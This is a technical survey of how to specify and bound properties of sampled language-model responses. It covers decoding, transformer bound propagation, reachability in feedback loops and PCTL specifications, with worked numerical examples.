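# Specifying and Guaranteeing Properties of Sampled Text from Language Models

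## From one network evaluation to a sampled response

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time. Each piece takes one evaluation of the network followed by a choice, usually a random one, and a finished answer may take hundreds or thousands of these steps. Developers and users mostly care about the finished answer. They may want it to be valid code, for example, or to contain no private email addresses or instructions for making a weapon. Neural-network verification, the field that develops mathematical proofs about what networks compute, has mostly studied single evaluations. Researchers have several ways of getting from a single evaluation to a guarantee about the finished answer, and these differ widely in what they prove and how much computation they need.

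### Tokens and the forward pass

A language model works on tokens, and a fixed procedure splits all text into these fragments, which are often shorter than a word. A model's vocabulary is the set of tokens it can use. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) puts vocabulary size in the tens of thousands or around a hundred thousand. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), a paper on verifying the responses of language models, gives about 150,000 for modern models.

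One evaluation of the network, called a forward pass, takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. The distribution has a sharp peak after "The capital of France is" and is flat after "The story begins with", which has many reasonable continuations. People often describe this step as predicting the next word. Aboulalaâ objects to the phrase because the network outputs the whole distribution, and picking one token from it is a separate decision.

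The last step inside the forward pass matters for later proofs. The network first computes one real number per token, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function. If z(v) is the logit of token v, then

P(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)), summing over every token u in the vocabulary.

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values sum to one. Adding the same constant to all the logits doesn't change the probabilities, so only the differences between logits matter. Since every value is positive, no token has probability zero in exact arithmetic. If at least one possible response breaks a rule, a model that samples from these unaltered probabilities has some chance of producing it. Useful statements about such a model therefore describe how probable a violation is.

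### The generation loop

Generation starts from the prompt, the text that the user or the application supplies. The loop, as *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models* (2025) describes it, has four steps:

1. Evaluate the network on the prompt and everything generated so far.
2. Choose one token from the next-token distribution.
3. Append that token to the sequence.
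4. Repeat, until the chosen token is a special end-of-sequence token or the text reaches a length limit.

The prefix is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far. The response is the finished token sequence, whether it ended on its own or reached the cap. A response of 500 tokens takes 500 forward passes, each on a prefix one token longer than the last. Wadhwa and colleagues measure the computation a verification needs mainly by the number of forward passes, because it does not depend on the hardware.

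Mathematically, the forward pass always gives the same distribution for the same prefix, and randomness enters only at the second step of the loop. Aboulalaâ describes that step as throwing a dart at a line of length one. The line is divided into pieces, one per token, each as long as its token's probability. The dart lands at a uniformly random point, and the piece it hits is the next token. Each throw is independent of the earlier ones, but the lengths of the pieces depend on earlier throws, because the network recomputes them from a prefix that contains all the tokens chosen so far.

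The probability of a whole response follows from the chain rule of probability. For a prompt p and a response with tokens t₁ to tₙ,

P(t₁ t₂ … tₙ | p) = P(t₁ | p) × P(t₂ | p t₁) × … × P(tₙ | p t₁ … tₙ₋₁).

Each factor is one entry of one next-token distribution, so n forward passes are enough to compute the probability of any response. Sampling tokens one at a time from the unaltered distributions produces each response with exactly this probability.

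The probability that a response has some property, such as containing a certain word, is the sum of these products over all responses with that property. The products over all possible responses sum to one if there is a length cap, or if generation eventually stops with probability one.

### Decoders

A decoder is the rule that turns next-token distributions into a response. The simplest is greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. It always gives the same response to the same prompt, but that response is not always the most probable one, as *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) points out. Suppose one first token has probability 0.6 and two continuations that each have probability 0.5, while another has probability 0.4 and a continuation with probability 0.9. Greedy decoding picks the first and produces a response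 of probability 0.3, even though the second leads to a response of probability 0.36.

Sampling draws the token at random instead. Most systems reshape the distribution before the draw, with one or more of these settings:

- **Temperature** T divides every logit by T before the softmax, which amounts to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. At T = 1 nothing changes. As T approaches 0 the result approaches greedy decoding, and as T grows all tokens become equally likely. No token drops out at any positive temperature.
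- **Top-k** keeps the k most probable tokens, sets the rest to zero and rescales what remains to sum to one. The number k stays the same whether the distribution is peaked or flat.
- **Top-p**, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, then rescales. The set shrinks when the network's distribution is concentrated and grows when it is spread out. Typical values of p lie between 0.9 and 0.95.

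Samplers conventionally apply temperature first, then top-k, then top-p. The order matters because a high temperature flattens the distribution, so more tokens enter the top-p set.

Top-k and top-p exist because responses are long. Aboulalaâ supposes that the implausible tokens at the bottom of the distribution together carry 3 per cent of the probability at each step. Over 500 tokens, the chance of never drawing one is 0.97 to the power 500, about 2 in 10 million. A single bad draw can spoil everything after it, because it becomes part of every later input. An event that is rare at each step can be almost certain over a long response. The same arithmetic applies to events much worse than an odd word.

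Greedy decoding is convenient for analysis because it removes chance, but *Extracting memorized pieces* describes it as rare in practice. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) calls random sampling the norm and treats greedy decoding as a special case of sampling in which the top token receives all the probability. A result about sampled responses can therefore cover greedy ones, but not the other way around.

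### What a verifier takes in and returns

A proof covers every input in a chosen region, whereas a test runs the network on only one input. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) gives this as the reason to verify networks in avionics or medical diagnosis, where testing cannot cover all the admissible inputs.

A verifier takes a network N, a condition that specifies a set of inputs, and a condition on the output. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines the problem as deciding whether N(x) satisfies the output condition for every input x in the set. The set is usually a small box around a reference input x₀, containing every x whose coordinates each differ from those of x₀ by at most some small ε. Researchers most often study local robustness. For a network that reads handwritten digits, this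 means that changing each pixel in a given picture of a 7 by at most ε never makes the network classify it as anything else.

Verifiers usually look for a counterexample, an input in the set whose output breaks the condition. If they prove that none exists, the property holds. If they find one, they return it, and anyone can check it by running the network. If they run out of time or give up, the property may or may not hold. A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever the verifier reports that it does. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) calls a verifier complete if it always proves the property when it holds and returns a counterexample when it does not.

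The field's annual competition, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), gives ten points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, none for an undecided case, and minus 150 for a wrong answer. Despite this penalty, SobolBox, one of the thirteen tools, can report that a property holds based on an estimate of the network's output range from sampling and optimisation. Its developer describes such results as high-confidence but unsound. The distinction between bounds that hold with certainty and bounds that hold with high confidence also arises for whole responses.

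One evaluation of a language model outputs logits or a next-token distribution, so a verifier can in principle bound those over a set of prompts. For example, it might prove that a certain token's probability stays below 0.01 after every prompt in the set.

### Why one evaluation is not enough

Such a proof covers one forward pass on inputs chosen in advance. A response needs a forward pass for every token, and each input after the first includes randomly sampled tokens. A proof about a set of prompts does not automatically extend to those prompts with one more token attached. With a vocabulary of 150,000, a single prompt leads to 150,000 possible inputs to the second forward pass and 22.5 billion to the third. These inputs grow in length and can differ completely in content, so they do not fit in a small box around a reference input. The decoder, which determines how often each input arises,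 is not part of the network that the verifier analysed.

Control engineers face a related problem when a network steers a system such as a car, because each output changes the situation that produces the next input. CORA, one of the competition's tools, can check that such a system keeps a safe distance over some stretch of time. Its developers call this closed-loop verification, as opposed to open-loop verification, which checks a network's outputs on a given set of inputs. Text generation is also a closed loop, with a random draw between each output and the next input. The competition itself considers the open-loop task. Until 2026 its standard language for writing properties, VNN-LIB 1.0, could not express a property that involved several applications of the same network, and this was one of the gaps that led to version 2.0.

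Wadhwa and colleagues state that existing verifiers are built for deterministic relations between input and output, and cannot handle the combination of random choice, repeated evaluation and decoding rules.

### A two-token example

A very small model shows the difference. It has a cap of two tokens and no end-of-sequence token. The first token is A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1. After A, the second token is X with probability 0.01 or Y with probability 0.99. After B, it is X with probability 0.9 or Y with probability 0.1. Suppose that X is something the response should not contain. The chain rule gives the probability of every possible response:

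| Response | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AX | 0.9 × 0.01 | 0.009 |
| AY | 0.9 × 0.99 | 0.891 |
| BX | 0.1 × 0.9 | 0.090 |
| BY | 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.010 |

In this model, finding the most likely next token after the prompt, A, takes one forward pass. Finding the greedy response, AY, takes two, one on the prompt and one on the prompt followed by A. A sampled response contains X with probability 0.009 + 0.090 = 0.099. Computing this probability takes a third forward pass, on the prompt followed by B, a prefix that greedy decoding never evaluates.

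About 91 per cent of the risk comes through B, the unlikely first token. A verifier could prove that X has probability at most 0.01 after A, the only place on the greedy path where X could appear, yet the probability of X in a sampled response is almost ten times that bound.

The third question also has no answer until someone fixes the decoder. The network stays the same in every row below, and so does any proof about its forward passes:

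| Decoder | Probability that the response contains X |
|---|---|
| Greedy | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.012 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 0.090 |
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 0.099 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.256 |

With p = 0.9, token A alone reaches the threshold at the first step, so B is never sampled and the response is always AY. Raising p to 0.95 makes B possible again and restores most of the risk.

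Real models show the same gap between greedy and sampled behaviour. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) gave four instruction-tuned models 100 harmful requests from the public JailbreakBench collection. None produced a harmful response under greedy decoding. The researchers then followed the most probable alternative continuations of each request and added up the probability of those that an automated judge labelled harmful. The totals ranged from 0.004 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 0.211 for Mistral-7B-Instruct. These figures depend on the judge's labels and exclude any harmful text on branches discarded to keep the search manageable, so the full probability of a response that the judge would call harmful could be higher.

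## What a verifier of a single forward pass can certify

Given a set of prompts, a verifier of one forward pass returns a range for each logit that holds for every prompt in the set. A short calculation turns these ranges into bounds on next-token probabilities. Computing tight ranges is harder, because current language models are transformers, which repeatedly multiply pairs of quantities that both depend on the prompt.

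### The set of prompts

A language model's first layer replaces each token with a list of numbers called an embedding. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, uses 768 numbers per token. Verifiers usually describe a set of prompts as a small region around the embeddings of one prompt. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) let every number in every token's embedding move by up to ε at the same time. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) change one word at a time and limit the sum of the absolute changes to its embedding.

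These regions contain very little text. Zhang and colleagues measured the distances between GPT-2's tokens and found that radii of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3 to 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest other token. A box of that size around a prompt therefore contains no other real prompt, and an ordinary forward pass already gives the exact next-token distribution for the original. The certificate shows that the network is insensitive to small numerical changes but doesn't cover any reworded prompt. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a ball around an embedding may contain few meaningful words, and suggest combining their verifier with methods that draw the region around chosen words.

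A set of word substitutions, defined by listing the allowed words at each position (synonyms, for example), contains only real prompts. With five candidates at each of six positions there are 15,625 prompts, and running the model on all of them is a valid verification. With twenty positions there are about 95 trillion, which is too many to run, so the verifier needs bounds that cover many prompts at once.

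### Pushing bounds through a transformer

Bound propagation starts with a range for every number in the input and computes a range for the result of each operation in turn, until it reaches the logits. The simplest version uses intervals. To add two numbers, it adds their lower ends together and their upper ends together. To multiply two numbers, it takes the smallest and largest of the four products of their ends.

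Intervals are sound, but they lose track of how quantities depend on each other. If x lies between 0 and 1 and y = 1 − x, interval arithmetic puts x + y between 0 and 2, although it always equals 1. Linear bound propagation instead bounds each number above and below by linear functions of the input. In this example it would store y = 1 − x and find that x + y is exactly 1. CROWN is a widely used method of this kind, and its extension α,β-CROWN won the 2025 annual competition described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025).

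Attention, the operation that sets transformers apart, lets each position in the text collect information from other positions. Units called attention heads do this, and GPT-2 small has 12 of them in each of its 12 layers. A head computes a query vector for the current position, and a key vector and a value vector for each position it can read. It then takes three steps, each of which the verifier has to bound.

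1. **Scores.** The head multiplies the query with each key, number by number, and adds up the products. Both factors vary with the input, so the result is not linear. If q lies between q_L and q_U, and k between k_L and k_U, then (q − q_L)(k_U − k) is never negative. Multiplying out gives q·k ≤ k_U·q + q_L·k − q_L·k_U, and the right-hand side is linear in q and k. Starting from (q_U − q)(k − k_L) gives a second upper bound. When both numbers lie between 0 and 1, the two bounds are simply q and k. At q = k = 0.5 the true product is 0.25, and either bound gives 0.5.
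2. **Weights.** A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The verifier bounds each weight from the ranges of the scores.
3. **Output.** The head adds up the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. This is again a product of two varying quantities.

Much recent work tries to choose better linear bounds for the products. Liu and colleagues start from an earlier verifier that always used the first of the two upper bounds, and mix the two separately for each product. On six-layer models, this certified regions with radii up to 3.6 times as large. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, also use adjustable linear bounds and report that the improvement over earlier methods grows with depth.

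A verifier can also tighten its bounds by using the fact that softmax weights sum to one. Suppose three attention weights lie in the ranges 0.5 to 0.7, 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.4. From the ranges alone, a verifier can't conclude that the first weight is larger than the second, because both could be 0.5. But the lower ends already sum to one, so the weights must be exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Zhang and colleagues build the sum-to-one constraint into their bounds.

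They use a similar fact for layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers in a transformer at a steady scale. It subtracts a vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. Before that last step, the vector's d numbers have mean zero and their squares sum to at most d, so none can exceed √(d − 1) in size. For GPT-2 small this limit is about 27.7, however loose the earlier bounds were.

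Even so, bounds loosen quickly with depth. Zhang and colleagues trained a small four-layer transformer and tried to certify, layer by layer, which position each attention head weights most. At ε = 0.005, the method certified 12.5 per cent of cases in the third layer and none in the fourth. A search found no counterexamples in 95 per cent of third-layer cases and 80 per cent of fourth-layer cases, so most of the failures came from loose bounds.

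*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) explains much of this looseness. A method that treats operations separately lets each one reach its own worst case, even if no single input could produce them all. In layer normalisation, for example, if the input moves within a ball of radius ρ, the squared changes can add at most ρ²/d to the variance. A verifier that bounds the coordinates one at a time has to allow (d − 1)ρ²/d, which in GPT-2 small is 767 times as much.

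Ataei proves that finding the exact worst case is NP-hard for a single attention head with just two tokens, if both vary inside boxes, so no known method can always close the gap in a reasonable time. If each token instead comes from a list of allowed words, the exact worst case for one head is quick to compute without trying every combination. But this result assumes that the tokens a head reads vary independently, and in deeper layers they don't, because attention has already mixed them.

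### From logits to next-token probabilities

Suppose the verifier has finished and proved that the logit z(j) of each token j lies between l_j and u_j. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by exp(z(t)) gives the probability of token t as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(z(j) − z(t))), summing over every token j other than t.

Each term in the sum grows when z(j) rises and shrinks when z(t) rises. The probability is therefore lowest when z(t) is at its lower bound and all the other logits are at their upper bounds:

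P(t) ≥ 1 / (1 + Σ exp(u_j − l_t)).

Reversing the roles gives the upper bound:

P(t) ≤ 1 / (1 + Σ exp(l_j − u_t)).

Ataei states the same pair of formulas for attention weights and proves that they are exact when every score can vary freely within its range. Using a temperature T divides each difference in the exponents by T.

Take a vocabulary of three tokens, with these proved ranges:

| Token | Logit range | Probability range |
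|---|---|---|
| yes | 2.0 to 2.4 | 0.665 to 0.830 |
| no | 0.5 to 1.0 | 0.121 to 0.254 |
| maybe | −0.5 to 0.0 | 0.042 to 0.100 |

The lower bound for "yes" is 1 / (1 + exp(1.0 − 2.0) + exp(0.0 − 2.0)), or 1 / (1 + 0.368 + 0.135), which is 0.665. Since the lowest logit for "yes" is above the highest logit for any other token, "yes" is also the most probable token for every prompt in the set. If "no" and "maybe" were both unwanted, their combined probability would be at most 1 − 0.665 = 0.335, which is slightly tighter than the sum of their separate upper bounds.

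These bounds quickly become uninformative as the logit ranges widen. If each range above kept its midpoint but extended 2 above and below it, the bounds on "yes" would be 0.05 and 0.99, which are true but exclude almost nothing.

A large vocabulary makes this worse. Suppose the top token's logit is at least 20 and each of 150,000 others is at most 5. The top token then has probability at least 0.956. If the verifier can only prove that the others are at most 8, the guaranteed probability falls to 0.52. Each unlikely token adds very little to the softmax denominator, but there are so many of them that slightly looser bounds on their logits greatly weaken the guarantee.

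The formulas also don't account for logits tending to move together. If every logit rises by 1, no probability changes, but the ranges have to widen to include the new values. Bounding the differences z(j) − z(t) directly avoids this, and Zhang and colleagues do so for attention scores. To certify that t is the top token, it is enough to show that all of these differences are negative.

### What verifiers achieve on transformers

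Recent results cover small models, small regions, or small parts of a network:

| Source | Network | What varies | What the method certifies | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Sentiment classifiers with 1 to 6 layers | One word's embedding | The predicted class stays the same | Radii up to 3.6 times those of an earlier verifier | 3 to 974 seconds on average for the most precise version |
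| Zhang and colleagues | BERT-tiny, a 2-layer sentiment classifier with 4.4 million parameters | All embeddings, by up to 0.0005, 0.001 or 0.002 | The predicted class stays the same | 98, 97 and 95 per cent of 100 inputs | 0.7 seconds per input |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-2 small, 12 layers | All embeddings, by up to 0.0005, 0.001 or 0.002 | The most probable next token stays the same | 98, 92 and 40 per cent of 50 inputs | About 22 seconds per input |
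| Ataei | Single attention heads of GPT-2 small | All tokens a head reads, by 0.1 to 1 per cent of their length | A limit on the head's output in one direction | Bound exceeds the largest output found by 0.9 to 9.8 per cent of the output's range | About 22 seconds per head |

The classifiers are smaller than language models, and they read a whole sentence and choose between a few labels once, instead of choosing from thousands of tokens at each of many steps. The one- to six-layer models that Liu and colleagues used also leave the variance out of their normalisation, which removes an operation that is difficult to bound.

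Ataei's figures show how standard bound propagation performs on just one of a real language model's 144 heads, without the effect of depth. When the tokens moved by 1 per cent of their length, CROWN's bound exceeded the largest output found by a median of 2.17 times the head's output range. Interval bounds exceeded it by 19 times that range. Both bounds are too loose to be useful at that radius.

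The GPT-2 result from Zhang and colleagues comes closest to a guarantee about a language model's next token. They approximate the network by a linear function around the original prompt and allow for the approximation's error, which avoids adding up errors layer by layer. They check the 20 most probable tokens in detail and use a cruder check for the other 50,237, based on how far the network's final internal vector can move. At the largest radius, 90 per cent of inputs passed the detailed check, but only 40 per cent passed both.

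The GPT-2 certificates are not strict proofs, although Zhang and colleagues describe them as sound. The method uses sampled points to estimate the error of the linear approximation and the movement of the final vector, then multiplies the estimates by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, a search found counterexamples to two certificates. The researchers raised the factor to 2 and found no failures, but they had chosen 2 because it removed the earlier failures, so this result is weak evidence that the factor is large enough.

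They do prove a bound on the error of the linear approximation, but on their small four-layer model it was 75 to 2,000 times as large as the sampled estimate. Replacing the estimates with proved bounds would therefore probably leave few certificates on GPT-2.

Scaling up also takes a lot of compute. On GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters, Zhang and colleagues certified only which positions the second layer's attention heads weight most. They succeeded in 41 per cent of cases, while a search found no counterexample in 91 per cent, and each input took about 45 minutes.

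These methods are still far from working on deployed language models. The 7-billion-parameter models that Kapoor and colleagues tested for harmful responses are more than fifty times the size of GPT-2 small, and current flagship models are far more capable than those 7-billion-parameter models. None of the results in the table gives a strict proof about the next token of a full language model, even for a region that contains only one real prompt.

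### Why the certificate stops at the first token

Even if a verifier produced a tight, strictly proved bound for the first token over a useful set of prompts, the second step would still need bounds for every prompt in the set followed by each token in the vocabulary. After n generated tokens, the number of possible prefixes for each prompt is the vocabulary size to the power n.

GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and each check takes 22 seconds, so checking every possible second-step prefix for a single prompt would take almost 13 days of computation. The third step would take about 1,760 years. Parallel hardware can shorten both times, but every further token multiplies the work by 50,257.

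A larger region could cover many prefixes at once, but it would have to stretch from one token's embedding to another's. Going by the figures from Zhang and colleagues, even a box just large enough to hold a token and its nearest neighbour has a radius about seven times the largest they tested, and at that largest tested radius their success rate had already fallen to 40 per cent. A box around the whole vocabulary would be far larger, and its bounds would almost certainly be vacuous.

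The other difficulty is that different prefixes have different next-token distributions, which tighter verification would not change. In the two-token model from the previous section, the unwanted token X had probability 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B, so any single bound that covers both prefixes must be at least 0.9. Combining per-token bounds over a response therefore requires either a bound for each prefix or one that holds for the worst prefix.

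Under greedy decoding, a top-token certificate guarantees only the first token of the output. If "yes" is the most probable next token for every prompt in the set, greedy decoding begins with "yes" for all of them, but the second token can still differ from prompt to prompt. To certify the second token, the verifier has to append "yes" to every prompt and run again, and so on for each further token.

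Certifying greedy decoding one step at a time keeps the number of prefixes from growing exponentially, because only one token can follow at each step, but the certificate has to succeed at every step. If each step succeeded 98 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a greedy response of 100 tokens would be certified about 13 per cent of the time.

A top-token certificate guarantees very little about sampled responses. It only ensures that every other token is less probable than the top one. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the top token could have a probability barely above 1 in 50,257. A sampled response can also leave the greedy path at the first token, and proofs about later steps on that path then no longer apply.

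### Networks in a feedback loop

Verifiers for control systems do analyze a network over many evaluations. The annual competition leaves out these closed-loop problems, but a separate friendly competition, ARCH-COMP, has a category for them. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the category's eighth edition, in which four tools worked on 12 problems.

One problem is a cruise controller that has to keep a safe distance when the car in front suddenly slows down. The network has five layers of 20 neurons and chooses a new acceleration every 0.1 seconds. The tool must show that the distance stays safe for 5 seconds, which takes 50 evaluations of the network. It does this by computing reachable sets, sets that contain every state the system could be in:

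1. Start with the set of possible initial states, given as ranges for the positions and speeds of the two cars.
2. Bound the network's output over that set, as an open-loop verifier would.
3. Compute a set that contains every state the cars could reach by the next evaluation, under any output within those bounds.
4. Repeat from the new set, and check that the distance is safe in every set along the way.

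If all the sets are safe, the controller is safe from every initial state in the first set. If any set includes an unsafe state, either the controller is unsafe or the sets are too large.

The sets tend to be too large because each one usually includes some states that the system can't reach, and the next step computes where those states lead as well. For example, if the state is a number x between −1 and 1 and the controller subtracts half of x at every step, the true state halves each time. An interval method that ignores the link between x and the controller's output combines the range of x with a correction between −0.5 and 0.5, so it puts the next state between −1.5 and 1.5. The set grows by half at every step. After ten steps the true state is within 0.001 of zero, while the bound allows anything from −58 to 58.

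Better tools track how the network's output depends on the state. CROWN-Reach, for example, combines linear bounds on the network with formulas for the machine's motion, and splits the initial set into smaller pieces so each piece needs less approximation. Nonlinear operations still add some error at every step, and splitting takes more computation.

Another ARCH problem is a little closer to text generation. An aircraft warning system issues an advisory every second, and when it advises "clear of conflict", the pilot may choose any of three accelerations. The network's output therefore doesn't fully determine its next input, and the number of possible paths multiplies with every such choice. But the pilot has at most three options at such a step, and a few numbers can describe the state.

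In text generation, the state is the whole prefix, which gets longer at every step, and each step has tens of thousands of possible next tokens. When a car moves for a tenth of a second, nearby states tend to stay near each other, so one set can cover them all. But two prefixes that differ in one token can lead to completely different continuations.

Reachable sets also leave out how likely each state is. Softmax probabilities are never zero, so if a model samples without truncation, its exact reachable set after n tokens is every sequence of length n, including every violation, whatever the model has learned. For sampled text, the calculation has to track the probability of each prefix as well as whether the model can reach it.

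## How to state a property of a whole response

To bound the probability that a sampled response breaks a rule, a verifier needs an exact description of the rule and of the process that generates the text. A small change in either description can invalidate the bound.

### Properties as sets

For a fixed prompt and decoder, a property is the set of responses that have it, and its probability is the sum of their probabilities. In the two-token model, the property "contains X" is the set of AX and BX, which has probability 0.099. If X is unwanted, this probability is the violation probability.

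Nobody can write out such a set of responses for a real model, because a vocabulary of V tokens allows V^L sequences of length L. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) instead define the set with an oracle, a fixed procedure that reads a response and returns 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless. The oracle can be a blacklist, a trained classifier or a human moderator, because their method needs only its answers. Any fixed oracle defines a set exactly, even if its labels make little sense. A bound proved with a classifier therefore covers the responses that the classifier labels harmful, and doesn't account for the classifier's mistakes.

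A list of banned tokens is the simplest oracle, but a model can often spell a banned word with several shorter tokens that are not on the list. Searching the text for the word avoids this problem.

### Generation as a Markov chain

A Markov chain is a random process that moves from state to state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Text generation is a Markov chain if each state is a whole prefix:

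1. The chain starts at the prompt.
2. From an unfinished prefix, it moves to that prefix plus one more token, with the probability that the decoder gives to the token.
3. A response that has ended, through an end-of-sequence token or at the length cap, is a final state. The chain stays there with probability 1.
4. Each state carries labels that depend on its text, such as "contains the forbidden string".

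The two-token model has seven states: the prompt, A, B and the four responses. Each prefix can arise in only one way, so the chain is a tree, and the probability of visiting a prefix is the product of the probabilities along the path to it. Each state must record the whole prefix, not just the latest token, because the network's next-token distribution depends on everything before it.

The number of states is finite but enormous if length is capped, and infinite otherwise. Katoen's definition in *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems* covers the infinite case because it allows any countable set of states. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, use a definition with finitely many states and fix a maximum length. Besides yes-or-no labels, they attach numbers to the states, such as the counts of male and female terms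 in the text so far, which they use to study bias.

### Writing specifications in PCTL

Hansson and Jonsson introduced probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) in 1994 as a formal language for statements about Markov chains. Two of its operators describe a single run of a chain. F means "eventually", so F harmful holds for a run that visits at least one state labelled "harmful". G means "always", so G harmless holds for a run in which every state is labelled "harmless".

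The probability operator P turns these into statements about all runs together. P≤0.01 [F harmful] means that the runs that ever visit a harmful state have a total probability of at most 0.01. The symbol ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". Four common requirements look like this:

| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| A forbidden string never appears | P≥1 [G ¬forbidden] |
| The output parses as JSON, a standard data format | P≥1 [F (finished ∧ valid)] |
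| The response becomes harmful with probability at most 0.01 | P≤0.01 [F harmful] |
| The response doesn't reverse a refusal | P≤0 [F reversed] |

Every run either always avoids the forbidden string or eventually contains it, so the two probabilities sum to 1. P≥1 [G ¬forbidden] is the same requirement as P≤0 [F forbidden], and P≥0.99 [G ¬forbidden] is the same as P≤0.01 [F forbidden].

Softmax probabilities are never zero, so a model that samples from them unaltered can produce any response within the length cap. If even one of those responses breaks a requirement with a threshold of 0 or 1, the model fails that requirement. Either the threshold has to allow for a few violations or the decoder has to remove the tokens that cause them.

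In the JSON formula, "finished" is true only in final states. Without it, the formula would accept valid JSON followed by a paragraph of chat. The weaker formula P≥1 [G (finished → valid)], where the arrow means "implies", requires only that a response is valid if it ends. A response that never ends satisfies this formula but not the one in the table.

The refusal requirement depends on the order of events. A state contains the whole text, so a label can record this order. The label "reversed" is true if the prefix contains a refusal followed by the refused help. But a small overall probability of reversal doesn't mean that refusals are reliable. If 2 per cent of responses contain a refusal and 30 per cent of these go on to reverse it, the overall probability is 0.006, so P≤0.01 [F reversed] holds.

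To require that refusals are reliable when they occur, the formula needs a second probability operator inside the first:

P≥1 [G (refuses → P≤0.01 [F reversed])]

Here "refuses" is true only at the prefix where the first refusal is complete. The formula requires that the probability of a later reversal be at most 0.01 from every such prefix the chain can reach. The example violates the formula because the average probability of reversal is 0.30, so at least one of these prefixes has a probability of 0.30 or more.

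Probabilistic model checkers, programs such as Storm, can evaluate formulas like these once someone has built the chain.

### Violations that show before the response ends

A safety property in the formal sense is one whose violation shows at some finite prefix and can't be undone by later tokens, whether or not the content is dangerous. "Never contains the string *password*" is a safety property, because once the string has appeared, every continuation contains it too. Nazeri and colleagues state the same condition for their set of undesired responses, which includes every longer sequence that begins with one already in the set.

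Safety properties are convenient because every violating response has exactly one first violating prefix. The violation probability is therefore a sum over the prefixes that are still free of violations:

violation probability = Σ (probability of reaching the prefix) × (probability that the next token causes the first violation).

The second factor is the per-step violation probability. In the two-token model it is 0 after the prompt, 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B, so the violation probability of the whole response is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.099, as before. A checker can also stop exploring a branch at its first violation and count the branch's full probability as violating.

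Many useful properties don't work this way. Take a response that should be valid JSON:

| Text so far | Valid JSON? | Can more tokens make it valid? |
|---|---|---|
| `{"age": 4` | No | Yes |
| `{"age": 4}` | Yes | Already valid |
| `{"age": 4}}` | No | No |

An oracle should check whether a prefix has some valid continuation. Requiring the prefix itself to be valid would reject a correct JSON object at its opening brace. "The text can still become valid JSON" is a safety property, since no continuation can repair the text after an extra closing bracket. This property doesn't guarantee that the response ever closes its brackets and stops, which needs a separate argument.

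A checker cannot detect violations of some requirements until the response ends. If a response to a medical question must include advice to see a doctor, that advice could still appear later in any unfinished response. Formally, the end-of-sequence token or the length cap makes this violation final too, so the practical difference from other requirements is whether a violation can be detected before then.

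Confusing a property of the finished response with a property of its prefixes can lead to false bounds. Suppose an oracle labels false statements, and a model begins its response with "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon" with probability 0.2. In 97 per cent of these cases it continues with "is a popular myth". If only the other 3 per cent make a false statement, the probability that a finished response does so is 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.006. But an oracle applied to every prefix would flag the opening words each time, giving a probability of 0.2. The model therefore meets a limit of 0.01 only when the oracle is applied to finished responses.

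Nazeri and colleagues assume that once their oracle labels a prefix harmful, it would label every continuation harmful too, and their lower bounds depend on this. A blacklist of words always satisfies the assumption, but a trained classifier might not, because its label can change as text is added. In the example, an algorithm that relied on the assumption would report a lower bound of 0.2 on the violation probability, more than thirty times the true value for finished responses.

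One solution is to count any prefix that the oracle flags as a violation. This gives a safety property for every oracle, but the rule is stricter. It makes sense if users see the text as it is generated, since they will have read the flagged part before any correction arrives. For harm, Kapoor and colleagues apply their judge only to complete continuations. For properties of intermediate text, they label every prefix in the tree and work backwards from the ends to get the probability at the prompt.

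### Responses that never end

Without a length cap, a model may have a positive probability of never producing the end-of-sequence token. The probabilities of all finite responses then add up to less than one, even though every next-token distribution sums to one. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du et al., 2022) calls a model tight if it stops with probability 1, and gives a small example of one that doesn't.

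Their model has two tokens, a and b, and each next token depends only on the one before. The text starts with a. After an a, the next token is a with probability 0.7 or b with probability 0.2, and the text ends with probability 0.1. After a b, the next token is always another b. The text ends only if the end-of-sequence token comes before the first b, which happens with probability 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 1/3. With probability 2/3, the text continues forever.

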